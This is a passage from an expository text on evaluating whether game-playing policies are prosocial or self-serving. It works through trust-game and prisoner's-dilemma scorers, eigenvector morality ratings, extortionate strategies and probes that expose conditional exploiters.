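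The figure was almost the same in sessions with 10 percent honest borrowers, in those with 33 percent, and in later sessions where no borrower had honest payoffs. But Schmidt points out that each estimate came from a single round, the first in which a substantial number of borrowers defaulted. When he used the data from all eight rounds, leaving out the first third of each session as practice, the homemade prior was about 20 percent when no borrowers were honest, 19 percent when a tenth were, and only 7 percent when a third were.

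Neral and Ochs (1992), in *The Sequential Equilibrium Theory of Reputation Building*, ran a more demanding test of the theory. They first used the same payoffs as Camerer and Weigelt and reported much the same results. Then they reduced what a selfish borrower could gain by defaulting. The theory predicts less lending after this change, although one might expect lenders to trust a borrower more when the temptation is smaller.

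In the running example, suppose keeping everything earned a selfish trustee 20 instead of 30, while returning half still earned 15. Returning half would then mean giving up only 5, which a one-in-four chance of earning 20 in the next round would make up for, so investors who had been sending half the time should now send a quarter of the time. The selfish trustee's probability of returning half should stay the same, because it depends on what makes the investors indifferent, and their payoffs have not changed.

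Neral and Ochs found that players responded to the new payoffs, but in the opposite direction from the theory's prediction. Schmidt adds that both parts of the prediction failed, since lenders did not cut back and selfish borrowers changed their strategy. A homemade prior cannot fix the prediction, because it changes when selfish borrowers should start to default but not how lenders should respond to a smaller temptation. When Schmidt fitted the model to these data, the estimated homemade prior was 6 percent with the original payoffs and 30 percent with the reduced ones. A belief about how many people are honest should not depend so heavily on the payoff for defaulting, so the estimate probably reflected errors in the model.

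Neral and Ochs's experiments also differed from Camerer and Weigelt's in that borrowers played only six rounds, all with the same lender, and the experimenters automatically repaid the loans whenever a borrower was of the honest type. These differences make the two sets of results hard to compare, but they do not explain the failed prediction, which was about the effect of changing payoffs within Neral and Ochs's own design.

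The data supported the general idea of reputation building better than the exact equilibrium. Schmidt compared the reputation models with a simple alternative in which players ignored the history and chose at random with fixed probabilities. The simple model fitted much worse than any reputation model that allowed for a homemade prior. Without such a prior, however, the standard theory predicts that nobody will lend when no borrowers have honest payoffs, and in that case it fitted worse than treating every decision as a coin toss.

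*Strategic Teaching and Equilibrium Models of Repeated Trust and Entry Games* (2002) explains the same kind of behaviour differently. In its model, lenders learn from experience, and a sophisticated borrower notices this and repays to teach them to lend. In 28 sessions of eight-round games, this model fitted modestly better than an equilibrium model in which players make mistakes, though both predicted much better than chance. Most players appeared to be sophisticated, and they became more so with experience. On either account, some people repay early because they expect to profit from it later.

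The evidence supports including trustees in the test set that are generous early and selfish late, with some defecting before round ten. Selfish borrowers began to default at various points before the end, and some trustees in Engle-Warnick and Slonim's five-round games stopped returning money in round three or four. A scorer that checks only round ten could catch a last-round defector but overrate a trustee that defects in round eight and returns half again in round ten. The rule for ordering policies still applies. If two trustees return half up to some round and keep everything afterwards, the one that defects later ranks higher, and both rank below the fair returner.

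## Scoring by payoffs and action counts

The simplest scorers use only the players' final payoffs or a count of cooperative moves. They need neither the trustee's code nor special tests, but five of the seven trustees in the test set are enough to show where they fail. The selective exploiter and the concealer play exactly like the fair returner in ordinary games with the trigger investor, so no score from those games, or weighted combination of scores, can distinguish the three.

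### Five trustees against the trigger investor

The last-round defector returns 15 in each of the first nine rounds, leaving each player with 15 per round. In round ten, the investor sends 10 and gets nothing back, and the trustee keeps 30.

investor's total = 9 × 15 + 0 = 135

trustee's total = 9 × 15 + 30 = 165

The taker keeps all 30 units in round one. The investor then stops sending and keeps its 10 units in each of the remaining nine rounds.

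investor's total = 0 + 9 × 10 = 90

trustee's total = 30 + 9 × 0 = 30

The table gives the totals for all five trustees, along with three other scores. The joint payoff is the sum of the two totals, and the payoff gap is the difference between them.

| Trustee | Investor's total | Trustee's total | Joint payoff | Payoff gap | Mean returned share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair returner | 150 | 150 | 300 | 0 | 0.50 |
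| Last-round defector | 135 | 165 | 300 | 30 | 0.45 |
| Minimal returner | 100 | 200 | 300 | 100 | 0.33 |
| Taker | 90 | 30 | 120 | 60 | 0 |
| Full returner | 300 | 0 | 300 | 300 | 1 |

The ordering rule ranks these trustees in eight of the ten possible pairs. It does not rank the fair returner against the full returner, or the last-round defector against the minimal returner.

**Own payoff.** Scoring trustees by their own total puts the minimal returner first and gets only three of the eight pairs right. All three involve the taker, who earns little only because this investor stops sending. If the investor sent 10 in every round regardless, the taker would earn 300 and the fair returner would still earn 150. A designer who tested the score only on these two trustees with this investor would see 150 for the fair returner and 30 for the taker, and might wrongly conclude that it rewards good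 conduct. Treating a low payoff as a sign of generosity doesn't work either, since the taker would then rank above the fair returner.

**Joint payoff.** Every trustee except the taker scores 300, because the total depends only on what the investor sends:

joint payoff = 100 + 2 × (total amount sent)

With the trigger investor, this score measures how long the trustee kept the investor investing. A trustee can do that by returning 10, 15 or 30.

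**Payoff gap.** Ranking by equality puts the taker (a gap of 60) above the minimal returner (a gap of 100), even though the minimal returner gives the investor its money back. The taker's theft ends the investments so early that neither player gets far ahead. The full returner comes last because the gap ignores which player is richer. Keeping the sign of the difference would create a new mistake by ranking the taker above the fair returner, since the investor finishes 60 units ahead of the taker but level with the fair returner.

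**Returned share.** The mean returned share gets all eight pairs right, as does the investor's total. However, the last-round defector scores only 0.05 less than the fair returner, even though it keeps everything in the one round where the investor cannot respond. In a 100-round game, the difference would be 0.005. A trustee that returned 13.5 out of 30 in every round would have the same mean of 0.45 as the last-round defector and leave the investor with the same 135 units. That trustee is slightly stingy but treats the investor as well in the last round as in earlier ones, which meets the second requirement of the scorer's target.

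Scoring by the lowest share instead of the mean would reveal the theft, but the last-round defector and the taker would both score 0.

The investor's total also depends on luck, since a fair returner looks like a taker if the first repayment is lost. The returned share avoids this error if the scorer records what the trustee sent back rather than what arrived, and ignores the nine rounds without an investment. Counting those rounds as zeros would reduce the fair returner's mean returned share from 0.5 to 0.05.

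### High welfare without concern for others

A learning experiment shows that the problem with joint payoffs arises in practice. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) trained groups of computer agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. They gave some agents a social preference, a term in the objective that depends on how the other agents are doing. Earlier methods calculated this term from the other agents' true rewards. In the new method, each agent learned to predict its own reward and used the same predictor to estimate the others' rewards from what it observed them doing.

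In one of the games, Clean Up, five agents earn a point for each apple they eat. Apples stop growing if waste fills a river, and cleaning the river earns nothing. Agents that valued the others' true rewards produced an average of 1,530 apples per episode, but the poorest agent got none of them and the two poorest did 96 percent of the cleaning. Agents that used the new method and disliked unequal outcomes produced 1,353 apples and divided both the apples and the cleaning much more evenly. Ranking by joint payoff would still put the first group higher.

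Mohamed and colleagues therefore also reported the lowest return of any agent and the Nash welfare, which is roughly the geometric mean of the agents' returns. For two players, the geometric mean is the square root of the product of their totals. In the running example it is

- 150 for the fair returner
- 149.2 for the last-round defector
- 141.4 for the minimal returner
- 52.0 for the taker
- 0 for the full returner

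This improves on the joint payoff, but theft in the last round lowers the score by less than one unit, and the full returner ranks below the taker. In Clean Up, Nash welfare did reflect the difference in sharing, at 70 for the agents that valued true rewards and 270 for the more equal group.

The results were harder to interpret in Commons Harvest, where seven agents eat apples that grow back faster when more apples remain nearby. Each agent gains by eating now, but a patch that the agents strip bare never recovers. This experiment included a control with no information about the others. One of the social preferences adds the following term to an agent's reward, where α sets its strength and φ sets how much weight the others get:

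α × (cos φ × own outcome + sin φ × average outcome of the others)

When φ = 0, the sine is zero and the formula no longer includes the other agents. It then only rescales the agent's own reward, so the control can show whether an improvement comes from the social part.

| Agents in Commons Harvest | Collective return | Nash welfare | Lowest return | Average time step at which apples were eaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
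| Own reward only | 211 | 30.1 | 27.9 | 46 |
| Control: own reward, rescaled | 302 | 42.0 | 31.2 | 108 |
| Value others' outcomes, estimated | 416 | 35.9 | 8.5 | 195 |
| Value others' outcomes, true rewards | 657 | 5.6 | 0.6 | 195 |

The control had the highest Nash welfare of any method in this game, and its worst-off agent had a higher return than the worst-off agent under any other method. Mohamed and colleagues concluded that agents could reach high welfare here without any preference about one another, and declined to treat this result as evidence of cooperation. The control's margin over the best social method is uncertain (42.0 ± 6.9 against 35.9 ± 3.9, over eight runs each), but the conclusion doesn't depend on it. The control also clearly outscored the ordinary selfish agents. The selfish agents, in turn, had much higher welfare than the group that valued true rewards, because they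 were equally poor.

The control's agents left apples uneaten for longer than the ordinary selfish agents did, so they may have been more restrained, whatever the cause. Someone scoring conduct could reasonably give them credit for that, but would have to measure restraint directly, as the last column of the table does, because agents who are equally poor can also get a respectable welfare score.

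### Four ratings for the prisoner's dilemma

Counting cooperative moves is the main alternative to adding up payoffs. The best-developed versions are for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the game that Dreber and colleagues used. Researchers often hold tournaments in which many programs play it against each other, and usually rank the programs by points. Singer-Clark (2014), in *Morality metrics on iterated prisoner’s dilemma players*, judged the programs' morality instead. He offered several ratings to represent different moral views and did not argue for any one of them.

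The cooperation rate is the number of turns in which a player cooperated divided by the number of turns it played. The good-partner rating is the fraction of games in which a player cooperated at least as often as its partner. EigenJesus gives more credit for cooperating with players who have high ratings themselves. EigenMoses does this too, and also gives credit for defecting against players with negative ratings and deducts it for cooperating with them. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) and *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) still use such measures, including for language models.

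EigenJesus and EigenMoses seem circular, because calculating anyone's rating requires everyone else's. Google's PageRank handles the same problem for web pages. It treats a page as important if other important pages link to it, and computes scores that are consistent with that rule. In *Eigenmorality*, Aaronson says that as a student around 1997 he proposed rating people the same way, using cooperation instead of links. Singer-Clark later wrote the code and tested it.

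### Working through an example

Axelrod is a software library for running these tournaments. Its documentation page *Calculate Morality Metrics* gives an example with four players. Cooperator always cooperates and Defector never does. Tit for Tat cooperates first and then copies its partner's last move. Grudger follows the grim trigger, cooperating only until its partner first defects.

Each row below gives one player's cooperation rate with each partner, including a copy of itself.

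| | Cooperator | Defector | Tit for Tat | Grudger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Defector | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit for Tat | 1 | 0.005 | 1 | 1 |
| Grudger | 1 | 0.005 | 1 | 1 |

Tit for Tat and Grudger each cooperate with Defector only on the first of 200 turns, a rate of 0.005. Their cooperation rate, averaged over the three other players, is (1 + 0.005 + 1)/3, or about 0.67. Both still get a perfect good-partner rating because Defector cooperates less than they do.

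For EigenJesus, we start by giving every player one credit. At each step, a player's new credit is the sum of its cooperation rates, each multiplied by the partner's current credit. After one step, Cooperator has 4 credits, Defector has 0, and Tit for Tat and Grudger have 3.005 each. In the next step, cooperating with Defector adds nothing because Defector has no credit, so Cooperator, Tit for Tat and Grudger each get 4 + 3.005 + 3.005 = 10.01. Every later step triples all the credits, so the proportions stay the same.

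A list of ratings with this property is an eigenvector of the table, and the factor it grows by (here 3) is the eigenvalue. The ratings come from the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. Only the proportions matter, so the library scales the ratings so their squares add up to 1. The three cooperative players each get 1/√3, or about 0.58, and Defector gets 0.

EigenMoses first converts each cooperation rate *r* to 2*r* − 1. Full cooperation stays at 1, full defection becomes −1, and the rate of 0.005 becomes −0.99. Let *c* be Cooperator's rating and *t* the rating that Tit for Tat and Grudger share. Defector's row is now the exact opposite of Cooperator's, so its rating must be −*c*. With eigenvalue λ, the ratings have to satisfy

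λ*c* = *c* − *c* + 2*t* = 2*t*

λ*t* = *c* + 0.99*c* + 2*t* = 1.99*c* + 2*t*

Cooperator gains from cooperating with a copy of itself but loses the same amount by cooperating with Defector. Tit for Tat and Grudger gain by refusing to cooperate with Defector. Combining the equations gives λ² − 2λ − 3.98 = 0, whose larger solution is λ ≈ 3.23, so Cooperator's rating is about 0.62 times Tit for Tat's.

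| | Cooperation rate | Good-partner | EigenJesus | EigenMoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| Defector | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.37 |
| Tit for Tat | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Grudger | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.60 |

All four ratings rank Defector last, but they differ on Cooperator because they count its generosity towards Defector differently. None distinguishes Tit for Tat from Grudger, because no player in this tournament defects just once. If a partner defected once and then cooperated again, Tit for Tat would defect for one turn and then return to cooperating, while Grudger would defect for the rest of the game.

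Singer-Clark's own tournament had a more varied set of players. According to Aaronson, the program that always cooperated had the highest EigenJesus rating, as was mathematically guaranteed, and more forgiving versions of Tit for Tat rated above the original. Tit for Two Tats, a more forgiving variant, had the highest EigenMoses rating, while Tit for Tat came sixth and the program that always cooperated fell below the median. The program that always defected came last on both measures, although this was not mathematically guaranteed for EigenMoses.

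### Objections to the ratings

Molnar, Hammond and Fu (2023), in *Reactive means in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, criticise the two eigenvector ratings on four grounds. The ratings do not account for noise (moves that go wrong by accident) or for who defected first. It is unclear how to extend them to games where the choices are less clearly kind or unkind. A player's rating also depends on who else is in the population.

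The objection about timing applies to all four ratings. Suppose one player defects in the first turn of a ten-turn game, its partner retaliates in the second, and both cooperate from then on. Both have cooperated in nine of the ten turns, so they have the same cooperation rate in that game and both count as good partners. Most people would judge the player who defected first more harshly. A flaw specific to the good-partner rating is that two players who defect in every turn both get a perfect score for their game, because neither cooperates less than the other.

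Molnar and colleagues consider dependence on the population the most serious problem, which an example from Aaronson illustrates. In a group of 100 players, 98 always cooperate with one another and always defect against the other two. Those two cooperate with each other and defect against everyone else. EigenJesus gives each member of the majority about 0.10 and each member of the minority 0, the same rating as a player who never cooperates with anyone. EigenMoses gives majority members 0.1 and minority members −0.1. Yet both groups follow the same rule: they cooperate with their own members and defect against outsiders. If the group sizes were reversed, the ratings would be too, even if no one changed their policy.

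To avoid this dependence, Molnar and colleagues average each measure over all opponents that cooperate with one fixed probability after their partner cooperates and another after their partner defects, with every combination of probabilities equally likely. The players under study have the same form. One of the four measures is the long-run cooperation rate. Another, "niceness", is the chance that after a round of mutual cooperation the opponent is the first to defect. Responsiveness is how much more likely a player is to cooperate after cooperation than after defection, and reciprocity is how often it repeats its opponent's previous move.

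In the prisoner's dilemma, a player's own payoff correlated at −0.99 with the cooperation rate and −0.72 with niceness, but only −0.07 with responsiveness and reciprocity. Ranking these players by own payoff would almost exactly reverse their ranking by cooperation.

The averaging gives each player a fixed rating, but it assumes a population in which every response is equally common. Such opponents are on average as likely to punish cooperation as to reward it, so a player who cooperates more gets no more cooperation in return. Real partners rarely behave this way. Responsiveness also fails to separate even a player that always cooperates from one that always defects, since both score zero, and the two tie on reciprocity as well. These scores may be reasonable measures of fair play, but they cannot serve alone as a scale from prosocial to self-serving.

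Aaronson concedes much of the criticism, and himself points out that the ratings ignore timing and that the players know nothing about how a partner has treated third parties. He doesn't think either eigenvector rating fully captures moral intuition, and he regards the choice between them as itself a moral judgment. He defends the ratings by comparing them to a search engine's ranking, which is very useful even though its designers need some prior idea of what makes a page important. The tournament results also matched intuition fairly well.

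EigenMoses has another advantage over simple counts for scoring trustees and investors, because its scores depend on whom a player refuses to cooperate with. A simple count treats every refusal as a fault, including an investor's refusal to keep paying a taker. However, EigenMoses may overcorrect by marking down people who are kind to everyone.

### Using the ratings in the trust game

To apply these ratings to the running example, we have to decide what counts as cooperation, the difficulty Molnar and colleagues raised about more complicated games. Suppose the investor cooperates by sending money and the trustee by returning at least the amount sent. The cooperation rate is then 1 for the fair, full and minimal returners, 0.9 for the last-round defector and 0 for the taker. The good-partner rating penalizes the last-round theft, because the trustee has cooperated nine times to the investor's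 ten, but it gives the last-round defector a score of 0, the same as the taker's.

Scoring players by the fraction of available money they hand over creates a different problem. The trigger investor sends everything it has, while the fair returner gives back only half of what it receives. By that measure, the full returner is the only good partner of the five.

When there is only one investor, the eigenvector ratings rank trustees in the same order as their cooperation rates. Each trustee's rating is its cooperation rate with that investor multiplied by the investor's own rating, which is the same for every trustee. Weighting partners by how they behave can change the order only if the trustees face several investors who behave differently.

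## Testing how a policy treats different partners

An examiner who can run a policy at will can choose its partners and decide what goes wrong during the game. The examiner needs this control to distinguish the selective exploiter from the fair returner, because both produce the same record when they play the trigger investor.

### A lost payment and a forgiving investor

To trigger the selective exploiter, an investor must end a round with nothing, even though the trustee is still returning half, and then send again. The examiner can create the loss by having the computer destroy the trustee's return in round three, in view of both players. Using an investor who sends 10 in every round, whatever happens, ensures that the investor sends again after the loss.

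The fair returner sends back 15 in all ten rounds, and one of those payments never arrives:

trustee's total = 10 × 15 = 150

investor's total = 9 × 15 = 135

The selective exploiter also returns 15 in the first three rounds. In round four the investor sends again, and from then on the exploiter keeps all 30:

trustee's total = 3 × 15 + 7 × 30 = 255

investor's total = 2 × 15 = 30

The table gives the trustee's total and then the investor's for each combination of investor and accident.

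| Investor | Return in round three | Fair returner | Selective exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger investor | Arrives | 150, 150 | 150, 150 |
| Trigger investor | Lost | 45, 100 | 45, 100 |
| Always sends 10 | Arrives | 150, 150 | 150, 150 |
| Always sends 10 | Lost | 150, 135 | 255, 30 |

With the trigger investor, the accident ends the investments for both trustees. When the investor always sends and there is no accident, the exploiter never meets an investor who has got nothing back. An examiner who changed one thing at a time from ordinary play would run the first three tests, see the two trustees behave identically in each, and might well stop there.

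The accident should come early, because a later one leaves a smaller difference between what the exploiter and the fair returner earn. If the return in round *k* disappears, the exploiter gains 15 × (10 − *k*) units more than the fair returner, which is 105 units for round three, 15 for round nine and nothing for round ten. The trustee must also be able to see the loss, or its condition is never met.

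Joint payoff is still a bad score here. The taker and this investor finish with a combined 300 units, while the fair returner and the investor finish with 285, because an accident cannot destroy money that the taker never sent back. The mean returned share, calculated from what the trustee sent, is a better score. It is 0.5 for the fair returner and 0.15 for the selective exploiter.

This probe covers only one situation, so a trustee that waits for a second forgiven loss before exploiting its partner would pass it. The examiner should therefore vary the number and timing of the losses. Validating a scorer also involves searching for self-serving policies that it scores as prosocial.

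### Extortionate strategies

A policy can also exploit its partner steadily, without a hidden condition that a probe could trigger. Press and Dyson (2012) showed how in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*. In their main example of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 per round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

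A memory-one strategy depends only on the previous round. It consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of that round. The table shows one of Press and Dyson's strategies. The "change" column gives the probability that the player cooperates next minus the player's previous move, counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0.

| Previous round | Own payoff | Partner's payoff | Chance of cooperating next | Change | (own − 1) − 3 × (partner's − 1) |
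|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3 | 3 | 11/13 | −4/26 | −4 |
| Only the partner defected | 0 | 5 | 1/2 | −13/26 | −13 |
| Only this player defected | 5 | 0 | 7/26 | 7/26 | 7 |
| Both defected | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every number in the "change" column is 1/26 of the number to its right. Over a long game, the player's rate of cooperation cannot keep rising or keep falling, so the changes must average out to zero. The last column must then average zero as well, whatever the partner does, which means that

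own average − 1 = 3 × (partner's average − 1)

If both players always defected, each would get 1 per round. The strategy ensures that its gain above that level is three times its partner's, and Press and Dyson call this 3 the extortion factor. Strategies that force a linear relation between the two players' payoffs are called zero-determinant strategies because Press and Dyson's proof uses a determinant that equals zero.

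Suppose the partner always cooperates. The extortionate player then cooperates at the rate *x* that solves

*x* = (11/13)*x* + (7/26)(1 − *x*)

which is 7/11, or 64 percent of rounds. It earns 3.73 per round on average and the partner earns 1.91. The partner cannot do better than this, because its payoff can rise only if the extortioner's rises three times as much, and both are highest when the partner always cooperates.

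Extortion can therefore look cooperative. This player cooperates in most rounds, and whatever it did last, it is more likely to cooperate if its partner has just cooperated. Together the two players score 5.64 per round out of a possible 6. A scorer that uses cooperation rate, responsiveness or joint payoff would therefore rate the strategy fairly well, even though a fully cooperative partner gets less than two thirds of what it would get from mutual cooperation. If the partner learns from experience, the examiner will also see the partner become more cooperative over time. Press and Dyson simulated a strategy with an extortion factor of 5 against a partner that adjusted its play in small steps to raise its own score. In all ten runs they plotted, the extortioner ended up with the highest score it could get, 3.94, while the partner got 1.59.

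An examiner can find the extortion factor by running the policy against several partners and comparing the two players' average scores. If the pairs of averages fall on a straight line, its slope is the factor. *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* explains that the definition of extortion requires an exact algebraic relation between the four probabilities. A policy with slightly different probabilities is therefore not strictly extortionate, even though it treats its partners almost as badly. Measuring how close the results come to such a line is more useful than asking whether the policy meets the definition.

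Press and Dyson also proved that a partner with a longer memory has no advantage over a memory-one player, because for any such partner, some memory-one partner would give the player the same score. A test of a memory-one policy over a long game can therefore leave out partners with longer memories. This shortcut doesn't work for testing the selective exploiter, which keeps everything long after the event that triggered it.

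The linear relation holds for long-run averages but can be quite inaccurate in a short game. Tit for Tat is the fair case, with a factor of 1. Yet over ten rounds against a player who always defects, it scores 9 and its opponent scores 14, because ten rounds are too few to average out the first-round loss.

### Generous strategies

Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied zero-determinant strategies that take mutual cooperation as their reference point instead of mutual defection. With the same factor of 3, the relation is

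own average − 3 = 3 × (partner's average − 3)

The partner's average cannot exceed 3, because the generous player's average would then exceed 3 too, and the pair can't earn more than 6 per round. So whenever play departs from mutual cooperation, the generous player loses three times as much as its partner. One strategy that enforces this relation always cooperates after mutual cooperation. It cooperates with probability 13/22 after a round in which only the partner defected, 1/2 if it alone defected, and 2/11 if both did.

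The next table gives each strategy's average payoff, followed by its partner's.

| Partner | Extortionate strategy | Generous strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 3.73, 1.91 | 3, 3 |
| Always defects | 1, 1 | 0.69, 2.23 |
| Extortionate | 1, 1 | 1.5, 2.5 |
| Generous | 2.5, 1.5 | 3, 3 |

The extortionate strategy never earns less than its partner, but in large groups it earns less than the generous strategy. When nearly everyone is extortionate, extortioners earn 1 from each other, while a lone generous player earns 1.5. When nearly everyone is generous, generous players earn 3 from each other, while a lone extortioner earns 2.5. In a group of two, the extortioner earns more than the generous player.

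In Stewart and Plotkin's simulations of populations of 100 players who tended to copy more successful ones, those that started with extortion evolved towards generosity. They also found that, to be safe from replacement in a population of that size, a generous strategy has to make its partner lose at least about half as much as the strategy itself loses, so the factor of 3 above is too lenient. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) likewise concludes that extortion cannot be the outcome of evolution, though it can help cooperation get started.

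Extortion can still work on people. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, participants played against extortionate and generous computer programs. In long games where people knew they were facing a computer, the extortionate programs earned more than the generous ones. Once participants had learned the game, they cooperated about as often with both kinds, so an examiner could not have identified the kind of program from its partner's cooperation rate.

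In the trust game, a trustee can enforce a linear relation between the two players' gains without remembering past rounds. If it always returns the same share of what it receives, the ratio between the gains stays the same however much the investor sends. For example, if the investor sends 10 and the trustee returns 12 of the 30 it receives, the trustee gains 18 and the investor gains 2, a ratio of 9 to 1. *Individualistic attitudes in Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma undermine evolutionary fitness* notes that unconditional strategies can also enforce linear relations in finitely repeated games.

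By this measure, however, even the fair returner has an extortion factor of 3, since it gains 15 and the investor gains 5. Returning half gives the players equal totals but unequal gains, because the investor starts the round with 10 units and the trustee with none. Equal gains would require a return of 20. The prisoner's dilemma doesn't have this problem because its players start from the same position. A designer who wants to measure extortion in the trust game must first decide whether fairness means equal totals, as in the running example, or equal gains.

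### Partners and rivals

*Partners and rivals in direct reciprocity* (Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak, 2018) classifies strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma by what they guarantee against any opponent. A partner strategy is willing to cooperate throughout, and if an opponent leaves it with less than the payoff for mutual cooperation, the opponent also gets less than that payoff. A rival strategy never earns less than its opponent.

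The generous strategy above is a partner, and the extortionate strategy and always defecting are both rivals. In a long game without errors, Tit for Tat is both a partner and a rival, because it ends up with about the same score as any opponent. Always cooperating is neither, since an opponent who always defects earns 5 each round while it earns 0. Stewart and Plotkin describe a closely related class, which the mathematician Ethan Akin called "good" strategies. If both players use them, each gets the payoff for mutual cooperation, and neither can gain by changing strategy alone.

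No finite set of tests can prove that a guarantee holds against every opponent, but testing a policy against two simple opponents reveals a lot. When the opponent always cooperates, a partner strategy cooperates too, while an extortionate rival earns more than the opponent. When the opponent always defects, a rival earns as much as the opponent, while an unconditional cooperator is exploited in every round.

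The labels do not apply neatly to trustees. An investor who never sends anything finishes the running example 100 units ahead, so no trustee can be sure of finishing at least level. The test with an unconditional cooperator still works, however. An investor who always sends 10 gives the trustee every opportunity to reciprocate, so if that investor fails to gain and no payment was lost, the trustee's conduct is the cause.

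### How rankings depend on the field

The Axelrod software library is named after Robert Axelrod, a political scientist who ran two tournaments for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Tit for Tat had the highest average payoff in both tournaments, the first with 14 entries and the second with 63.

Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, recovered the original code of all 63 programs and reran the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit for Tat won 63 percent of the reruns. A program by Otto Borufsen, which came third in Axelrod's original run, won 31 percent. Axelrod ran the tournament only once, and with different random numbers he would have had a different winner more than a third of the time.

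Knight and colleagues added every combination of up to four strategies from a pool of 209 to Axelrod's tournament, and Tit for Tat still won between 61 and 85 percent of the time, depending on how many they added. But when they entered all 209 at once, the highest-ranked of Axelrod's original entries, Borufsen's, came 16th. Most of the strategies above it were trained by machine rather than designed by people. They cooperated with one another and seem to have exploited weaker programs.

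Rare errors also changed the rankings. When each move by the original 63 entries had a 1 percent chance of going wrong, Borufsen's program fell to tenth and Tit for Tat finished below it. The average cooperation rate fell from 75 to 65 percent, and the new winner cooperated slightly less than average. Knight and colleagues point out that this comparison is a little unfair to the original entrants, who might have written more forgiving programs if the rules had included errors.

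Tit for Tat did well in 1980 partly because the first tournament's results were already public, and many entrants designed programs to get along with it. In *Direct reciprocity among humans*, Rossetti and Hilbe (2023) likewise conclude from several tournaments that Tit for Tat's success depends on the other strategies and on the error rate.

Measures of a strategy's conduct also depend on its opponents. Tit for Tat cooperated in 92 percent of moves in the reconstructed tournament, 89 percent when Knight and colleagues added the strategies from a smaller tournament by Stewart and Plotkin, and 73 percent in that smaller tournament. Its rule was the same each time, but someone who didn't know that the opponents differed could mistake the lower figures for a change in the strategy.

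An average over all opponents gives most weight to the type of program people happened to submit most often. A scorer should report results for each partner separately, and any average should use weights the designer has chosen and can defend. The set of partners can be small. Axelrod found that scores against five of the programs predicted a program's overall average almost perfectly, and Knight and colleagues confirmed this, with the five scores accounting for 96 percent of the variance. But a small set that predicts average payoffs may still leave out the one partner a selective exploiter would cheat.

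### Ability profiles behind high scores

Melting Pot is a collection of simulated worlds for testing how computer agents interact, including versions of Clean Up and Commons Harvest. Twenty-three teams entered agents in a contest that used 51 new scenarios, each pairing a world with unfamiliar partners. The organisers listed the social demands of each scenario, such as reciprocity, forgiveness or following a convention.

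In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used these lists to estimate the abilities behind each entry's results. Their model gives every entry an ability between 0 and 1 for each of seven demands, plus a base chance that replaces the ability when a demand is absent. The expected score in a scenario is the product of the seven resulting numbers, so strength in one ability cannot make up for weakness in another.

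For example, suppose entry A has a base chance of 0.95 but a reciprocity of only 0.4, while B has a base chance of 0.9 and a reciprocity of 0.8.

| | Entry A | Entry B |
|---|---|---|
| No demands | 0.95⁷ = 0.70 | 0.9⁷ = 0.48 |
| Reciprocity required | 0.95⁶ × 0.4 = 0.29 | 0.9⁶ × 0.8 = 0.43 |
| Average if a quarter of scenarios require reciprocity | 0.60 | 0.47 |

A wins the contest, although B does better whenever reciprocity matters.

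Tešić and colleagues found a similar pattern in the real entries. Higher-scoring entries had clearly higher base chances, meaning they did well where the scenario made no social demands. Some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocity and at following conventions than some of the leaders. The winner used hand-written rules for particular worlds, which fits the suspicion that some teams did well by concentrating on scenarios where cooperation brought little benefit.

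These profiles estimate abilities from scores, and several demands occurred in only a few scenarios. Tešić and colleagues also kept only the demands that went with lower scores, and interpreted profiles only for entries where the model explained more than a quarter of the variation in scores on fresh data. The finding about base chances is therefore more secure than any single entry's figure for forgiveness or reciprocity. It also suggests that any contest should compare each entry's results in scenarios with and without social demands before adding them up.

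### Choosing the game

A test reveals nothing about prosociality if a selfish player and a prosocial one would make the same moves. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, measure how far a game pulls the two apart. Suppose each of *n* players keeps a share *s* of their reward and divides the rest equally among the others. A player then receives

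*s* × own reward + (1 − *s*) × average reward of the others

The self-interest level is the largest *s* at which everyone still prefers to cooperate. It ranges from 1/*n*, where players must care about everyone equally, to 1, where cooperating is already in each player's own interest. In a single round of Press and Dyson's prisoner's dilemma, a player whose partner cooperates gets 3 after the exchange by cooperating and 5*s* by defecting, so the player prefers to cooperate if *s* is below 0.6. If the partner defects, the player prefers to cooperate if *s* is below 0.8. Both conditions must hold, so the self-interest level is 0.6.

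We can apply the same idea to a trustee choosing between always returning half and always keeping everything. How demanding the test is depends on the investor. With the trigger investor, even a completely selfish trustee prefers to return half, so the level is 1 and the test cannot detect prosociality. With an investor who always sends, keeping everything earns the trustee 300 and the investor nothing. After the exchange, keeping everything is worth 300*s* to the trustee and returning half is worth 150, so the level drops to 0.5, the lowest possible for two players.

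In complicated games, nobody can calculate the required level of reward sharing by hand, so Willis and colleagues estimated it through training. They first trained agents selfishly, then gradually made them share more until the group did about as well as agents with a fully shared reward. With seven agents in each game, the level was between 0.29 and 0.33 for Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 for Clean Up. These ranges are approximate because each setting had only five training runs.

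A third Melting Pot game, Externality Mushrooms, turned out not to be a social dilemma. Red mushrooms reward only the agent that eats them, while green ones give a larger total reward that everyone shares. But eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so an agent that eats green ones gains later when the others eat green ones too. Agents that ate mostly red mushrooms had failed to learn this. Counting green mushrooms as generosity would therefore have measured how well the agents had learned to serve their own interests.

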